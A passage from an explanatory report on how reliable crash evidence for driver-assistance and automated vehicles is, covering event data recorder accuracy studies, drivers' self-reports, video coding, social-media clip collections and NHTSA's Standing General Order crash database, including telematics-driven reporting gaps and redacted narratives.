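In a decision made public on February 20, 2026, Bloom rejected Tesla's request to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. On July 9, several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and a coalition led by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment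 or at least reduce the punitive damages, Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reported. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and news outlets had reported no ruling by late 2026.

### Access to the next snapshot

The plaintiffs were lucky to recover the snapshot. The police had kept the computers, nothing had overwritten the deleted file, and the lawyers found someone who could read it. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today. The NTSB needed Ford's help to decode the BlueCruise modules, but a family suing a manufacturer has to get that help from its opponent. When only one company holds a record and can decode it, the record's value as evidence depends on how well others can obtain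 it and check the company's interpretation.

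## Studies that check recorders, reports and video

The lawyers in the Key Largo case could check Tesla's claims because a deleted copy of the snapshot had survived in the car. Researchers plan similar checks by measuring the same crash or driving in two ways. They look at both the size and the pattern of the disagreements. Averaging many cases reduces random error, which scatters readings on both sides of the true value, but it doesn't remove systematic error, which pushes readings in the same direction each time.

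Most errors have a systematic part and a random part. In *Evaluation of Event Data Recorder Based on Crash Tests*, the delta-V from 25 recorded events differed from the reference value by about 4 percent on average. The root mean square difference, which measures the typical size of an error regardless of direction, was about 11 percent. The scatter around the average was therefore √(11² − 4²), or about 10 percent. Most of the error was random, so an investigator with a single crash would gain little by correcting for the 4 percent.

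### Recorded speed in laboratory crashes

Crash laboratories run cars into barriers at a known speed, so a recorder's speed reading is easy to check. *Validation of Event Data Recorders in High Severity Full-Frontal Crash Tests* (Tsoi, Hinch and colleagues, 2013) examined EDRs from 41 model year 2012 vehicles that had hit a barrier at 56 km/h (35 mph). The recorded speed was off by an average of 0.58 km/h, or 1 percent.

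NHTSA stopped reading the recorders from its own crash tests after 2012, which cut off the main supply of data on newer cars. For *Accuracy of 2016-2022 EDRs in IIHS crash tests* (2024), King, Rich and colleagues instead bought airbag modules from a salvage yard. The modules came from cars of 15 brands that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had crashed. In 42 tests at about 64 km/h (40 mph), the last recorded speed was on average 0.2 km/h below the laboratory's figure, with errors ranging from 2.2 km/h too low to 1.9 km/h too high. The two highest readings came from Tesla Model Ys, and all four Toyotas read low, so there may be small systematic differences between makers, but the samples are very small.

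An error of 2 km/h wouldn't change any conclusion about the Katy crash, where the car reached 73 mph on a 30 mph street. But a laboratory crash is the easiest case for a recorder, because the car rolls straight at the barrier at a constant speed. US regulation doesn't guarantee the same accuracy on the road. It requires the recorded speed to be within 1 km/h of the speedometer reading, but no federal rule specifies how accurate a passenger car's speedometer must be.

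The IIHS tests also couldn't check the pedal readings. Webster, Clyde and colleagues (2014), in *Accuracy of Recorded Driver Inputs in Toyota Part 563 EDR*, checked the accelerator, brake, steering and cruise control data in Toyotas and found that the EDR recorded them accurately. They compared the EDR data with data on the car's internal network, so they didn't check the pedal sensors, whose readings critics dispute in unintended acceleration cases.

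Engineers have begun to test data from driver assistance systems in the same way. Bartholomew and Heydinger (2025), in *Analysis of OEM Collision Avoidance Data Outputs during VRU Testing*, drove a car toward targets and compared its data on detections and timing with measurements from independent instruments. Bartholomew, Arnett and Guenther (2026), in *Evaluation of PAEB Performance of a GM vehicle*, made the same comparison for the pedestrian emergency braking of a 2023 GMC Sierra, driving forwards and in reverse. They tested only at low speeds, so their results don't show how well such data describe a detection at 70 mph.

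### Why hard braking distorts recorded speed

Most recorders calculate a car's speed from the size of its tyres and how fast the wheels or the transmission's output shaft are turning. The calculation works while the tyres roll without slipping. Under hard braking, the wheels turn too slowly to match the car's speed, and if they lock, they stop turning while the car keeps sliding.

If a car is travelling at 50 mph and hard braking slows its wheels to 86 percent of their normal rolling speed, the recorder logs 43 mph. If the wheels lock, it may log 0 mph while the car is still travelling at nearly 50 mph. Wheelspin causes the opposite error, so the recorder can log 30 mph when a car stuck on ice is barely moving.

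Bortles, Biever and colleagues (2016), in *A Compendium of Passenger Vehicle Event Data Recorder Literature*, pooled the results of 27 papers that compared recorders with independent instruments. In steady driving, the speed errors were small and mostly low. At the onset of hard braking, one recorder read 7 mph too low at 50 mph, and another read 12 mph too low at 35 mph. The second error would badly mislead an investigator, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A car needs about 2.3 times as much distance to brake to a stop from 35 mph as from the recorded 23 mph.

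Delay can make the reading too high instead. The recorder saves the latest speed available on the car's network, which may be slightly out of date. A car braking at 0.8 g loses about 14 km/h in half a second, so a reading half a second old would be about 14 km/h too high. In one series of road tests, the recorded speed stayed within 2.3 km/h of the GPS speed in steady driving, but ranged from 7 km/h too low to 15 km/h too high under heavy braking.

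Wheel slip is a systematic error, and an investigator who knows when the driver braked can avoid much of it by starting from the last reading before braking. A changed tyre size is harder to classify because it shifts every speed reading from one car by the same percentage, but the errors partly cancel out across a large sample, where some cars have larger tyres than the maker fitted and others smaller.

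In the Katy, San Antonio, Philadelphia and Key Largo crashes, the driver didn't brake before impact, so braking slip can't have distorted the recorded speeds. Slip matters more in crashes where the driver braked.

### Recorded delta-V

The recorder calculates delta-V by adding up readings from an acceleration sensor during the impact. Several limits of the recorder make this total too low. Recording starts only after the acceleration passes a threshold, so the gentle beginning of a crash is missing, and a long crash may outlast the recording time. Many sensors also can't register more than 40 to 50 g, so they cut off the peaks of a violent impact, an effect called clipping.

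Bortles and colleagues describe an extreme example, in which a 2007 Lexus hit a barrier at about 50 mph and its recorder reported a delta-V about 20 mph too low. The crash had crushed the floor under the airbag module and broken the module's mounting, and the acceleration had probably exceeded the sensor's range. Severe crashes can therefore make recorder data less reliable.

Newer recorders did better in the IIHS tests. King and colleagues had laboratory data for 26 tests in which 40 percent of the car's front hit the barrier, and every recorded forward delta-V was within 10 percent of the laboratory's. In four of 15 tests with a 25 percent overlap, the two differed by more than 10 percent. King and colleagues got a third measurement by tracking markers on the cars' roofs in overhead video, shot at 500 frames per second, rather than trusting the laboratory sensor over the recorder as engineers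 normally would.

| Car | EDR | Laboratory sensor | Video | Known problem with the laboratory sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subaru BRZ | 61 km/h | 26 km/h | 62 km/h | Fitted at a 90-degree angle |
| Ford Mustang Mach-E | 51 km/h | 27 km/h | 52 km/h | Broke loose during the test |
| Tesla Model Y | 31 km/h | 24 km/h | 33 km/h | None noted |
| Toyota Corolla Cross | 57 km/h | 51 km/h | 57 km/h | None noted |

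The video was closer to the EDR than to the reference in all four tests. Without the video, the study would have attributed large errors in the reference measurements to the recorder. Crash investigators risk the same mistake when they have only two sources that disagree and assume they know which is more accurate.

Sideways delta-V was much less reliable. In the 40 percent overlap tests, the EDRs recorded an average of 6.2 km/h and the laboratory sensors 13.7 km/h. The impact made the cars spin, and points at different distances from the centre of a spin move sideways at different speeds. Many EDRs were ahead of the car's centre of gravity and the laboratory sensors were behind it, so both readings could be accurate for their own locations. King and colleagues corrected for the EDR's position, but the result still differed from the video by more than 100 percent in two cars. The true sideways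 speeds were small, which inflates the percentages, but an investigator still shouldn't rely on an uncorrected figure.

Real crashes have no laboratory sensor, but when two cars hit each other, their recorders can be checked against each other. Each car's mass multiplied by its delta-V should give the same number, because the momentum one car loses is the momentum the other gains. If a 1,500 kg car loses 20 km/h when it hits a 2,000 kg car from behind, the second car should gain 15 km/h. Fix, Wilkinson and Siegmund (2024), in *Comparing Event Data Recorder Data (EDR) in Front/Rear Collisions*, applied this test to 189 crashes in which both recorders had saved a delta-V. They found that 10 to 13 percent of the recorded values may be wrong by more than 10 percent. A mismatch doesn't show which recorder is wrong, and the sample excludes crashes in which either recorder saved no delta-V.

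The recorder may not save anything when the car hits something light. Bortles and colleagues describe 37 tests in which General Motors vehicles struck a pedestrian dummy at 5 to 39 mph. Only 16 tests produced a recording. The cars were models from 2004 or earlier, but newer recorders also need a trigger to save data. Crashes with pedestrians and cyclists are therefore more likely to be missing from the data than crashes with other cars.

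### Recorders compared with crash reconstruction

Before recorders were common, investigators estimated delta-V from the depth of the damage and the stiffness of the vehicle, using software such as NHTSA's WinSmash. Gabler, Hampton and Hinch (2004), in *Crash Severity*, report that delta-V was still unknown for about 40 percent of inspected vehicles in the national crash sample for 2001. They compared recorder data with reconstructions in more than 500 crashes from 2000 to 2002 to see whether the recorded value could replace the estimate. They concluded that recorders could greatly improve investigations, but that those available at the time had their own limitations.

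In *Frontal Crash Reconstruction Compared to Event Data Recorders* (2023), Watson, Bonugli and Greenston compared reconstructed delta-V with recorded delta-V for 1,739 vehicles in frontal crashes from 2017 to 2021. The reconstructed values were 20 percent lower overall, but the gap varied with crash severity.

| Delta-V | Reconstruction compared with EDR |
|---|---|
| Up to 16 km/h | Too high |
| 16 to 24 km/h | 10 percent too low |
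| 24 to 32 km/h | 19 percent too low |
| 32 km/h and above | 25 percent too low |

The difference between recorded and reconstructed delta-V is mostly a systematic error, and it affects medical decisions. Some cars automatically call for help after a crash and estimate the risk of serious injury from the recorded delta-V, but engineers built the formulas for these estimates from reconstructed values. Among people with serious injuries, the average delta-V was 57 km/h in the recorder data and 45 km/h in the reconstructions. A formula based on reconstructed values will therefore overestimate the severity of a crash recorded at 57 km/h.

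Reconstructions can also be accurate on average but far off for one type of crash. In Gabler and Sharma's *Accuracy of WinSMASH in Rear Crashes Using Event Data Recorders*, the reconstructions of 140 rear impacts were 4.5 percent too low on average. They were 2 percent too low when the full width of the car was hit and 18 to 22 percent too low when only part of it was, probably because the stiffness values came from full-width impact tests.

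Part of the difference comes from what each method measures. WinSmash calculates the change in speed up to the moment of greatest crush, while a recorder also includes the rebound. If a car hits a wall at 50 km/h and bounces back at 5 km/h, its total delta-V is 55 km/h, but WinSmash would count only 50. Both studies also treat the recorder value as correct. That is reasonable for the 25 percent gap in severe frontal crashes, which is much larger than the usual recorder error, but less so for a gap of 4.5 percent.

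### A seat belt disagreement with two explanations

Investigators traditionally used the state of the car, medical reports and an interview with the driver to judge whether the driver had worn a seat belt. Drivers have a reason to say they were buckled, since driving without a belt is illegal in most of the United States. Gabler, Hampton and Roston's *Estimating Crash Severity* compared these judgements with recorder data from General Motors cars in 210 crashes. The two sources agreed in 70 percent of them. In 60 crashes, the investigators listed the driver as buckled but the recorder showed the belt was unbuckled, and in two the reverse happened.

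Such a lopsided result can't be due to random mistakes, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the error came from the drivers and how much from the recorders. False statements by drivers are an obvious explanation. General Motors also told NHTSA that some early recorders could wrongly log an unfastened belt if the crash cut their power or the sensor's wiring, which would produce the same pattern. Checking the belts for marks left by the load of a crash could help separate the two.

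### What drivers report about their own driving

Studies of self-reported driving mostly concern habits, such as how far people drive or whether they drive at night. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2019) compared older drivers' answers with objective measurements of their driving in LongROAD, a US study. The comparison covered 2,131 drivers, far more than most such studies. All but one of the reported behaviours were related to the matching measurement.

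A correlation between reported and measured mileage doesn't show that the reports are accurate. If every driver reported half of their true mileage, the reports would correlate perfectly with the measurements even though every answer would be 50 percent too low. Researchers could still use such answers to rank drivers by mileage, but an investigator couldn't use them to establish how far a particular person drove. Many people can't give a figure at all. When researchers fitted recording devices to the cars of 61 drivers aged 67 to 92 for a week, only 53 percent tried to estimate their distance.

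Groups of drivers can also describe similar driving differently. *Sex differences evident in self-reported but not naturalistic measurement of driving patterns* (2018) covers 343 drivers aged 75 and over on the outskirts of Sydney. Men were 3.85 times as likely as women to report having driven beyond their local area in the past year, and 1.81 times as likely to say they did not avoid driving at night. But the journal version, *Sex differences evident in self-reported but not objective measures of driving* (2018), reports that a driver's sex did not predict any of the GPS measurements. This looks like a systematic difference in reporting, but the GPS monitoring lasted one week and the question about leaving the local area covered a year. Some men may therefore have made long trips that the devices missed.

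Judgements of driving style have a similar problem. *Estimation of the Driving Style Based on the Users' Activity* compared drivers' ratings of their own style with data from GPS and acceleration sensors. The overall correlation was 0.51, so the ratings accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in the measurements. The paper attributes the mismatch to unreliable self-assessment, which is probably part of the explanation. But the sensor measure is also imperfect, because it counted driving as aggressive whenever acceleration, braking or turning exceeded 2.5 m/s², which would include braking hard to avoid a child.

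The review *Comparison of Findings Reported by Self-Report and Objective Measures Of Driving Exposure* (2017) started with 4,426 articles and kept only 20 that used both self-reports and objective measures. Some found general agreement between the two, and others did not. Useche, Faus and Alonso (2022), in the review *Is safety in the eye of the beholder?*, write that most of the few available studies suggest a systematic gap between how people see their own behaviour on the road and what other data show.

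None of these studies asked drivers which mode their car was in. Mileage estimates are a poor guide to how accurately drivers would answer, because they require mental arithmetic. Both Ford drivers were right that the automation was on, but two cases are too few to show how often drivers are wrong. Researchers could measure this by asking drivers at random moments what the car is controlling and comparing their answers with the automation log.

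Drivers also know about events that nothing else recorded. *SAVeD* (Zhai, Abdel-Aty and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that more than two-thirds of minor and damage-only crashes go unreported. A scrape in a car park may be too gentle to trigger an EDR, so the driver's memory can be the only record of it. NHTSA has used a national telephone survey to estimate how many crashes are never reported to the police and so are missing from police files. Such a survey still misses crashes that people forget or prefer not to mention.

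Interviews about trust and expectations have a similar advantage. Drivers interviewed before anything goes wrong have no blame to avoid, unlike George McGee, who testified about Autopilot after his crash. These drivers' answers would show what they expect of a system, but not whether that expectation caused a particular crash.

### How researchers turn video into data

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers put cameras and data loggers in people's cars and record their ordinary driving for weeks or months. Trained coders then label selected footage frame by frame, marking where the driver is looking, such as the road, a mirror or a phone, and any secondary task, such as eating or typing. NTSB staff reviewed the cabin video from the Tempe crash in much the same way.

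People who code video make random errors when they misjudge a frame, and systematic errors when their rules shift measurements in one direction. For example, they could time a glance away from when the driver's eyes leave the road or from when they reach the phone. The second rule makes every measured glance slightly shorter. The NTSB and the Tempe police may have timed Rafaela Vasquez's last look up differently because they used different rules.

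Researchers usually have two coders label the same footage to see whether they agree. The raw percentage of agreement can be misleading, because drivers look at the road most of the time. Suppose two coders each label 1,000 frames, with 900 marked "road" and 100 marked "away", and agree on 940. That is 94 percent. But two people assigning those labels at random would agree on 82 percent of the frames (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance:

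κ = (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.67

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each coder marked 100 frames as "away", but only 70 of those frames were the same. The "away" frames matter most in a study of distraction.

Even when two coders agree closely, their labels can be wrong. Both could mistake a look at a phone for a look at the road, as Ford's monitoring system did in the NTSB's test. Researchers studying partial automation also have to match the video with the car's log to establish when the automation was engaged.

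Video measures physical movement much better. Jorgensen, Swinford and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Several Tesla Dashcam Angles for Model 3 and Y*, used footage from Teslas to measure the speed of nearby GPS-equipped vehicles. The results were within 2 km/h of the GPS speeds. To calculate speed from video, an analyst divides the distance a vehicle moved between two frames by the time between them, so the frame rate must be correct. A car that covers 10 metres in 15 frames, at 30 frames per second, is travelling at 72 km/h. If the camera failed to save one frame and the analyst counts only 14, the result is 77 km/h.

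### What social media clips leave out

Zhai and colleagues built SAVeD, a collection of 2,119 clips involving cars with driver assistance. They searched more than 300,000 videos from platforms including YouTube, BiliBili and Douyin for phrases such as "self-driving vehicle near miss". The collection contains 1,040 collisions, 602 near misses and 477 system errors that a driver corrected. It includes many events that official crash files omit, particularly near misses.

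The clips are a very unusual sample of driving. Somebody had to save each video, think it worth posting and describe it in words that the search would find, which is more likely for dramatic events than dull ones. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their counts of system errors don't reflect how often each error happens on the road, but they draw firmer conclusions from the crashes. The share of crashes that happened on highways was 12.9 percentage points higher with hands-free systems, and they suggest that the systems may struggle there. But systems such as Ford's BlueCruise operate hands-free only on highways, so a larger share of hands-free crashes would happen there even if the systems performed equally well everywhere.

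The lower share on local streets doesn't show that hands-free systems handle those streets better, either. The shares for each type of system add up to 100 percent, so a higher share on highways means a lower share elsewhere. Researchers would need the miles driven on each type of road to compare the risks.

The clips also contain no record of the car's internal state. Zhai and colleagues inferred whether automation was on from captions, the car's model and year, and the driver's hands and gaze where visible. In one example, a car swerved 1.2 seconds before a head-on collision, and the caption and the car's model indicated that the system was on. But a caption is a driver report, and it can't establish whether the software or the driver turned the wheel, which was also unresolved in Katy.

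In one of the collection's main measurements, cars in the crash clips began evasive action an average of 1.07 seconds before impact. Zhai and colleagues compare this with human reaction times of roughly 0.6 to 1.3 seconds. But reaction time is measured from when a hazard appears, and the 1.07 seconds is counted back from the collision, so a system could take 3 seconds to notice a hazard and still swerve 1.07 seconds before hitting it. The crash clips also exclude early swerves that succeeded, because those are among the near misses.

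SAVeD also estimates the time to collision from the footage, a calculation that magnifies small errors. Software estimates the distance to an object in successive frames and derives its approach speed from the difference. If a car is 20 metres away in one frame and 19.5 metres away in the next, a thirtieth of a second later, it is approaching at 15 metres per second and will arrive in 1.3 seconds. If the second distance is overestimated by 1 percent, the approach speed appears to be about 9 metres per second and the estimated time rises to 2.2 seconds. Smoothing the estimates over many frames reduces random error but can blur a sudden swerve or brake.

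### Slow motion and perceived intent

An accurate video can still lead viewers to a wrong judgement. In *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016), Caruso, Burns and Converse showed people surveillance footage of a real killing and replays of violent contact in American football. People who watched in slow motion judged the act more intentional than those who watched at normal speed. They felt the person had more time to act, even when they knew how much time had really passed. Showing people both versions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

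This bias is systematic, so adding more jurors would not cancel it out. It is a particular problem for crash evidence because the important events often last only a second or two, and investigators have to slow the footage to analyse them. A slowed video of a driver glancing down and up could make a brief lapse look like a decision. The experiments concerned violence that looked deliberate, and viewers may judge a driver's inattention differently. Cruise gave reporters a slowed video of the San Francisco collision. That car had nobody inside, so the same bias might not apply, but viewers could still overestimate how much time its software had to respond.

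### Applying findings from ordinary driving to crashes

Speed readings from steady driving should apply well to a crash without braking, because the wheels behave the same way in both. Results for self-reports are harder to apply to crashes. A driver facing a manslaughter charge has a much stronger reason to lie than a volunteer in a mileage study. But a person may remember a single frightening event better than a year of routine trips, so errors in crash accounts could be larger or smaller than those found in mileage studies.

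Video of ordinary driving is useful mainly as a comparison. People often look away from the road without crashing, so a glance away before an impact doesn't establish that the glance caused it. Suppose coders find drivers looking at a phone in 30 percent of clips from just before crashes, but in only 10 percent of clips of ordinary driving. The odds of phone use are then 3.9 times as high before a crash. That would be good evidence that phone use raises the risk of a crash, provided the two sets of clips match in traffic, road type and use of automation.

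A group result like this can't show whether distraction contributed to a particular crash. Vasquez looked down for 34 percent of the time her car was moving on public roads, so there was about a one in three chance that she would be looking down at any moment, whether or not a crash was coming. The NTSB's calculation that an attentive operator would have had time to stop is better evidence that her distraction mattered.

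## The US national database of automation crashes

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes that happened while driving automation was on or shortly after it went off. Cruise submitted its incomplete accounts of the San Francisco collision under this order. NHTSA publishes the reports with some details removed, and they form the only national file of such crashes. The file is large enough to compare groups of crashes, but it includes only crashes that companies find out about, and they find out in very different ways.

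### Which crashes companies must report

The Standing General Order (SGO) applies to the manufacturers, developers and operators it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Drivers and independent dealers have no duty to report. A company that breaks the order risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

A crash on a public road is reportable if the automation was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and the result was serious enough. NHTSA says the 30 seconds allow for the handover between automated and manual driving, and for drivers confused about which mode the car is in. Without an allowance, companies could leave out crashes like the one in Key Largo, where Autopilot aborted 1.65 seconds before impact.

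The table shows the thresholds since June 16, 2025, when the order's third amendment took effect.

| Result of the crash | Level 2 system | ADS |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag fires, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed | No report | Report within five days |
| Property damage only | No report | Report by the 15th of the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the ADS vehicle did the striking |

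Before the amendment, companies also had to report Level 2 crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, and ADS companies had to report almost any physical contact. The NTSB's 2026 report on the Ford crashes still lists towing among the Level 2 criteria, but NHTSA's current page on the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, does not. Comparing 2024 with 2026 therefore mixes two definitions of a reportable crash.

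NHTSA needs approval from the White House budget office to collect this information. Its last approval, from March 2023, was for three years, and in May 2026 it asked for three more years. It had received fourteen comments by then, and one commenter wanted to end Level 2 reporting, but NHTSA left the order unchanged. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

A company must report a crash once it has "notice" of it, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Notice can come from any source, including a lawsuit or a news story. NHTSA wants to hear of allegations early, while the evidence is fresh. The company must update the report if it later receives important new information, but it doesn't have to look for any, so a record can remain an unverified claim.

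### Four fields in each record

Four fields in NHTSA's data dictionary matter most for judging how good the evidence in a record is. The descriptions below come from the June 2025 edition, published just as the amendment took effect.

| Field | What the company enters | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Source | How it first learned of the crash: complaint or claim, telematics, police, field report, testing, media or other | Whether it later checked the facts another way |
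| Automation system engaged | The highest-level system that was on during the 30-second window or the crash: Level 2, ADS or unknown | Whether the system was on at impact |
| Data availability | Whether there is EDR data, a police report, telematics, a complaint or video | What those records contain |
| Narrative | Up to 4,000 characters on what happened before, during and after the crash | Anything the company leaves out or redacts |

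An empty box under data availability means only that the company didn't report having that kind of data. A researcher who counts empty boxes as missing video would probably overstate how often video is missing.

Reports filed quickly can lack important details. A car may send its maker an alert within minutes of an airbag firing, but the alert doesn't show whether anyone was hurt. NHTSA's *Summary Report* (2022) covers the first 392 Level 2 crashes in the database, and companies had given the severity of injuries for only 98 of them. Eleven of those 98 crashes were serious or fatal, but this is a poor estimate of the share among all 392, because companies may be more likely to learn about injuries when they are severe.

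### How telematics shapes the count

The NTSB found that from July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla reported 2,439 Level 2 crashes, about 85 percent of the total. One other carmaker reported 99, and another reported 60. According to the count on NHTSA's website, the remaining 17 reported no more than 31 each.

Tesla's share of cars with these systems is far below 85 percent. A study of nine other carmakers, which together make up 80 percent of the US passenger fleet, found that 54 percent of their 2023 models had the equipment for Level 2 driving. Owners of those cars may use it less than Tesla owners do, but the NTSB thought that differences between the systems could not alone explain such a large gap in reports.

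The source field offers a better one. Telematics was the source for about 74 percent of all reports, and 95 percent of those were Tesla's. The share for the other carmakers follows from these figures:

- Tesla's telematics reports were 0.74 × 0.95, or 70.3 percent of the file.
- Other makers' telematics reports were the remaining 3.7 percent.
- Other makers' reports of every kind were 15 percent of the file.
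- Telematics was therefore the source for 3.7 / 15, or about 25 percent, of other makers' reports.

The equivalent figure for Tesla is 83 percent. Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure for the other makers could be between about 21 and 28 percent, still far below Tesla's.

Without any of the telematics reports, Tesla's share of the reports would fall from 85 to about 56 percent. Excluding them all overcorrects, because Tesla would have heard about some of those crashes from owners anyway. Tesla's remaining lead could come from more driving with the system on, more crashes per mile or both. The data can't show which, because companies don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars travel.

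In the 2022 summary, Honda reported the second-highest number of crashes, after Tesla and ahead of Subaru. Telematics and customers' complaints or claims were the most common sources that year. NHTSA warns that a carmaker with limited telematics may learn only from its customers that the automation was on. If a customer doesn't mention it, and nothing else indicates it, the crash may never enter the database. Other customers may say the system was on when it wasn't. A record based only on a customer's account is a driver report. A carmaker's place in the ranking therefore depends partly on how many of its customers complain and what they say.

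The counts have also risen steeply. *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) reports 236 Tesla crashes for July 2026, compared with an average of about 45 a month from 2021 to 2025. NHTSA expects about 3,700 Level 2 reports a year from all makers, more than they filed in the first four and a half years combined. The 2025 amendment narrowed the criteria for Level 2, so a broader definition can't explain the rise. The rise could come from more driving with the systems on, better crash detection or worse software, but without mileage data it is again hard to tell which matters most.

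### How Ford learned of two fatal crashes

Ford filed 35 Level 2 reports over the same four and a half years, according to NHTSA's archived data. The agency's website shows only 31, probably because NHTSA decided that some of the crashes didn't have to be reported. The NTSB traced how the company had learned of all 35.

| Source | Reports |
|---|---|
| Driver or the driver's representative | 16 |
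| Complaint to NHTSA | 2 |
| Telematics | 2 |
| Social media search | 1 |
| NTSB inquiry | 1 |
| Another developer of automated driving | 1 |
| Ford's own test operation | 1 |
| Unknown | 11 |

Even the two telematics entries may not show a customer's car alerting Ford to a crash. One involved Ford's testing of a system under development. In the other, according to the narrative, the driver reported the crash. Ford's telematics may not have detected any customer's crash, unless they detected some of the 11 unknown cases.

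The social media search found the San Antonio driver's forum post 13 days after that crash, and Ford notified NHTSA the next day. The NTSB inquiry about the Philadelphia crash came a month after it happened. Ford met its legal duty in both cases, because the deadline runs from the day a company learns of a crash. If the San Antonio driver hadn't posted, or the Pennsylvania officer hadn't contacted the NTSB, that crash could have stayed out of the database for much longer.

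Ford already had data from the Philadelphia car. The car's 911 Assist system had begun an emergency call about two seconds after the impact and sent Ford data on the crash, but nothing about BlueCruise. Other telematics showed that BlueCruise was on, but didn't include airbag deployment. Ford could probably have identified the crash by matching the two sets of data, but it had designed neither system to find reportable crashes. In the San Antonio crash, 911 Assist made no emergency call. It is off by default and needs a paired phone, and the driver had probably never switched it on.

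Even good telematics misses some crashes. About 17 percent of Tesla's reports, or roughly 400 crashes, listed a source other than telematics. A car can't send data if it has no mobile signal or if the crash destroys its antenna. A system that relies on airbags to detect crashes would also miss a collision with a pedestrian that didn't set off an airbag, although the order covers such collisions. Tesla's count is probably more complete than its competitors', but still incomplete.

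### What researchers learn from the narratives

Driverless cars avoid part of this problem because their operators monitor them closely. But their records are hard to compare with human crashes because, until the 2025 amendment, operators had to report scrapes that most drivers would never mention to the police. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), used the narratives to separate these scrapes from crashes that drivers would normally report to the police.

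The 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 covered 977 separate incidents once updates and duplicates were removed. Of these, 239 were excluded for one or more of three reasons: in 107, the automation was not driving in the time leading up to the crash; 88 happened off public roads; and 76 weren't really crashes, such as a car running over small debris. Another two were excluded because their narratives were too incomplete to use.

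For the remaining 736, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the vehicle had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, or 22 percent.

The comparison with human drivers depends heavily on that judgement. Waymo's cars had 372 of these crashes with nobody in the driver's seat, over about 50 million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles |
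|---|---|---|
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.5 |
| "Yes" and "maybe" (the study's choice) | 64 | 1.28 |
| All | 372 | 7.4 |
| Human drivers, police-reported | 900,509 | 4.06 |

The study's choice of which crashes to count puts Waymo's crash rate 68 percent below that of human drivers. Counting every crash, however minor, would put it well above. The study's approach is much fairer because the human figure includes only police-reported crashes. But it required three people to read hundreds of crash narratives, and Teoh and colleagues call the method unsustainable as fleets grow.

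They also checked their coding against signs of police involvement elsewhere in the records. Police were involved in 16 percent of the crashes coded "no", 42 percent of those coded "maybe" and 68 percent of those coded "yes". They took this as a sign that their estimate of reportable crashes was, if anything, too high. But those percentages imply that police were involved in about 180 crashes, more than the 159 coded as reportable, which suggests that the estimate was not too high. Police may be more likely to attend a crash involving a robotaxi, and even raising the estimate from 159 to 180 would leave Waymo's rate far below the human one.

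Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read the crash narratives and assembled 2,450 ADS incidents from 2021 to 2026. The instructions told the model to code only what the narrative supported and to answer "unknown" when the information was missing. For example, Jang excluded a crash if the model answered with a clear "no" on whether the automation was on at impact, but kept it if the answer was "unknown". These instructions discourage the model from inventing facts, but they can't supply details that the company left out.

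Jang compared the narratives with the other fields to measure how often that happened. In 20 of the 112 crashes where the record showed that an airbag had fired, the narrative didn't mention it, and the model coded the crash as too minor to report to the police. The model did the same with 237 of the 512 crashes in which the record named a police agency but the narrative gave no sign of one. Teoh and colleagues avoided the airbag problem by counting a deployment noted anywhere in the record.

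The companies' wording also affected the coding. In 26 crashes, the damage location fields indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other one. The model coded only seven of these that way, although its instructions were to judge by the points of contact and ignore fault. Human readers might make the same mistake, since a company can describe a crash accurately and still make its car sound like the one that was hit. Jang therefore used the damage fields for the main analysis of who struck whom in rear-end crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle rarely struck the other vehicle.

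Some coded fields also have problems. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator, so a researcher who selects only "none" gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Towing is a poor sign of severity because fleet operators collect a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is slight. In 791 crashes, only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle did. If any tow counts as a sign of a serious crash, backing crashes look about ten times as common among automated vehicles as among human drivers, but no backing crashes remain in the sample if only a tow of the other vehicle counts.

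### What redaction hides

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA must withhold the information until its chief counsel rules on the request, so a redaction doesn't mean the agency has agreed that the information is a trade secret. NHTSA also removes personal information, including the exact date and the street address. Nearly all the narratives in the IIHS study contained redactions, and some were blacked out completely.

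Journalists have searched the file for deaths that nobody had publicly linked to automation. In September, *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reported that four of the Tesla crashes in July 2026 were fatal and that none of the four had been publicly linked to Autopilot or Full Self-Driving (FSD). In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three.

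These discoveries are useful, but the order defines "engaged" loosely, so the term doesn't establish that the system was on at impact, let alone that it caused a death. The engagement field also doesn't distinguish Autopilot from Full Self-Driving, since both are Level 2. The system version might distinguish them, but Tesla can ask NHTSA to withhold it.

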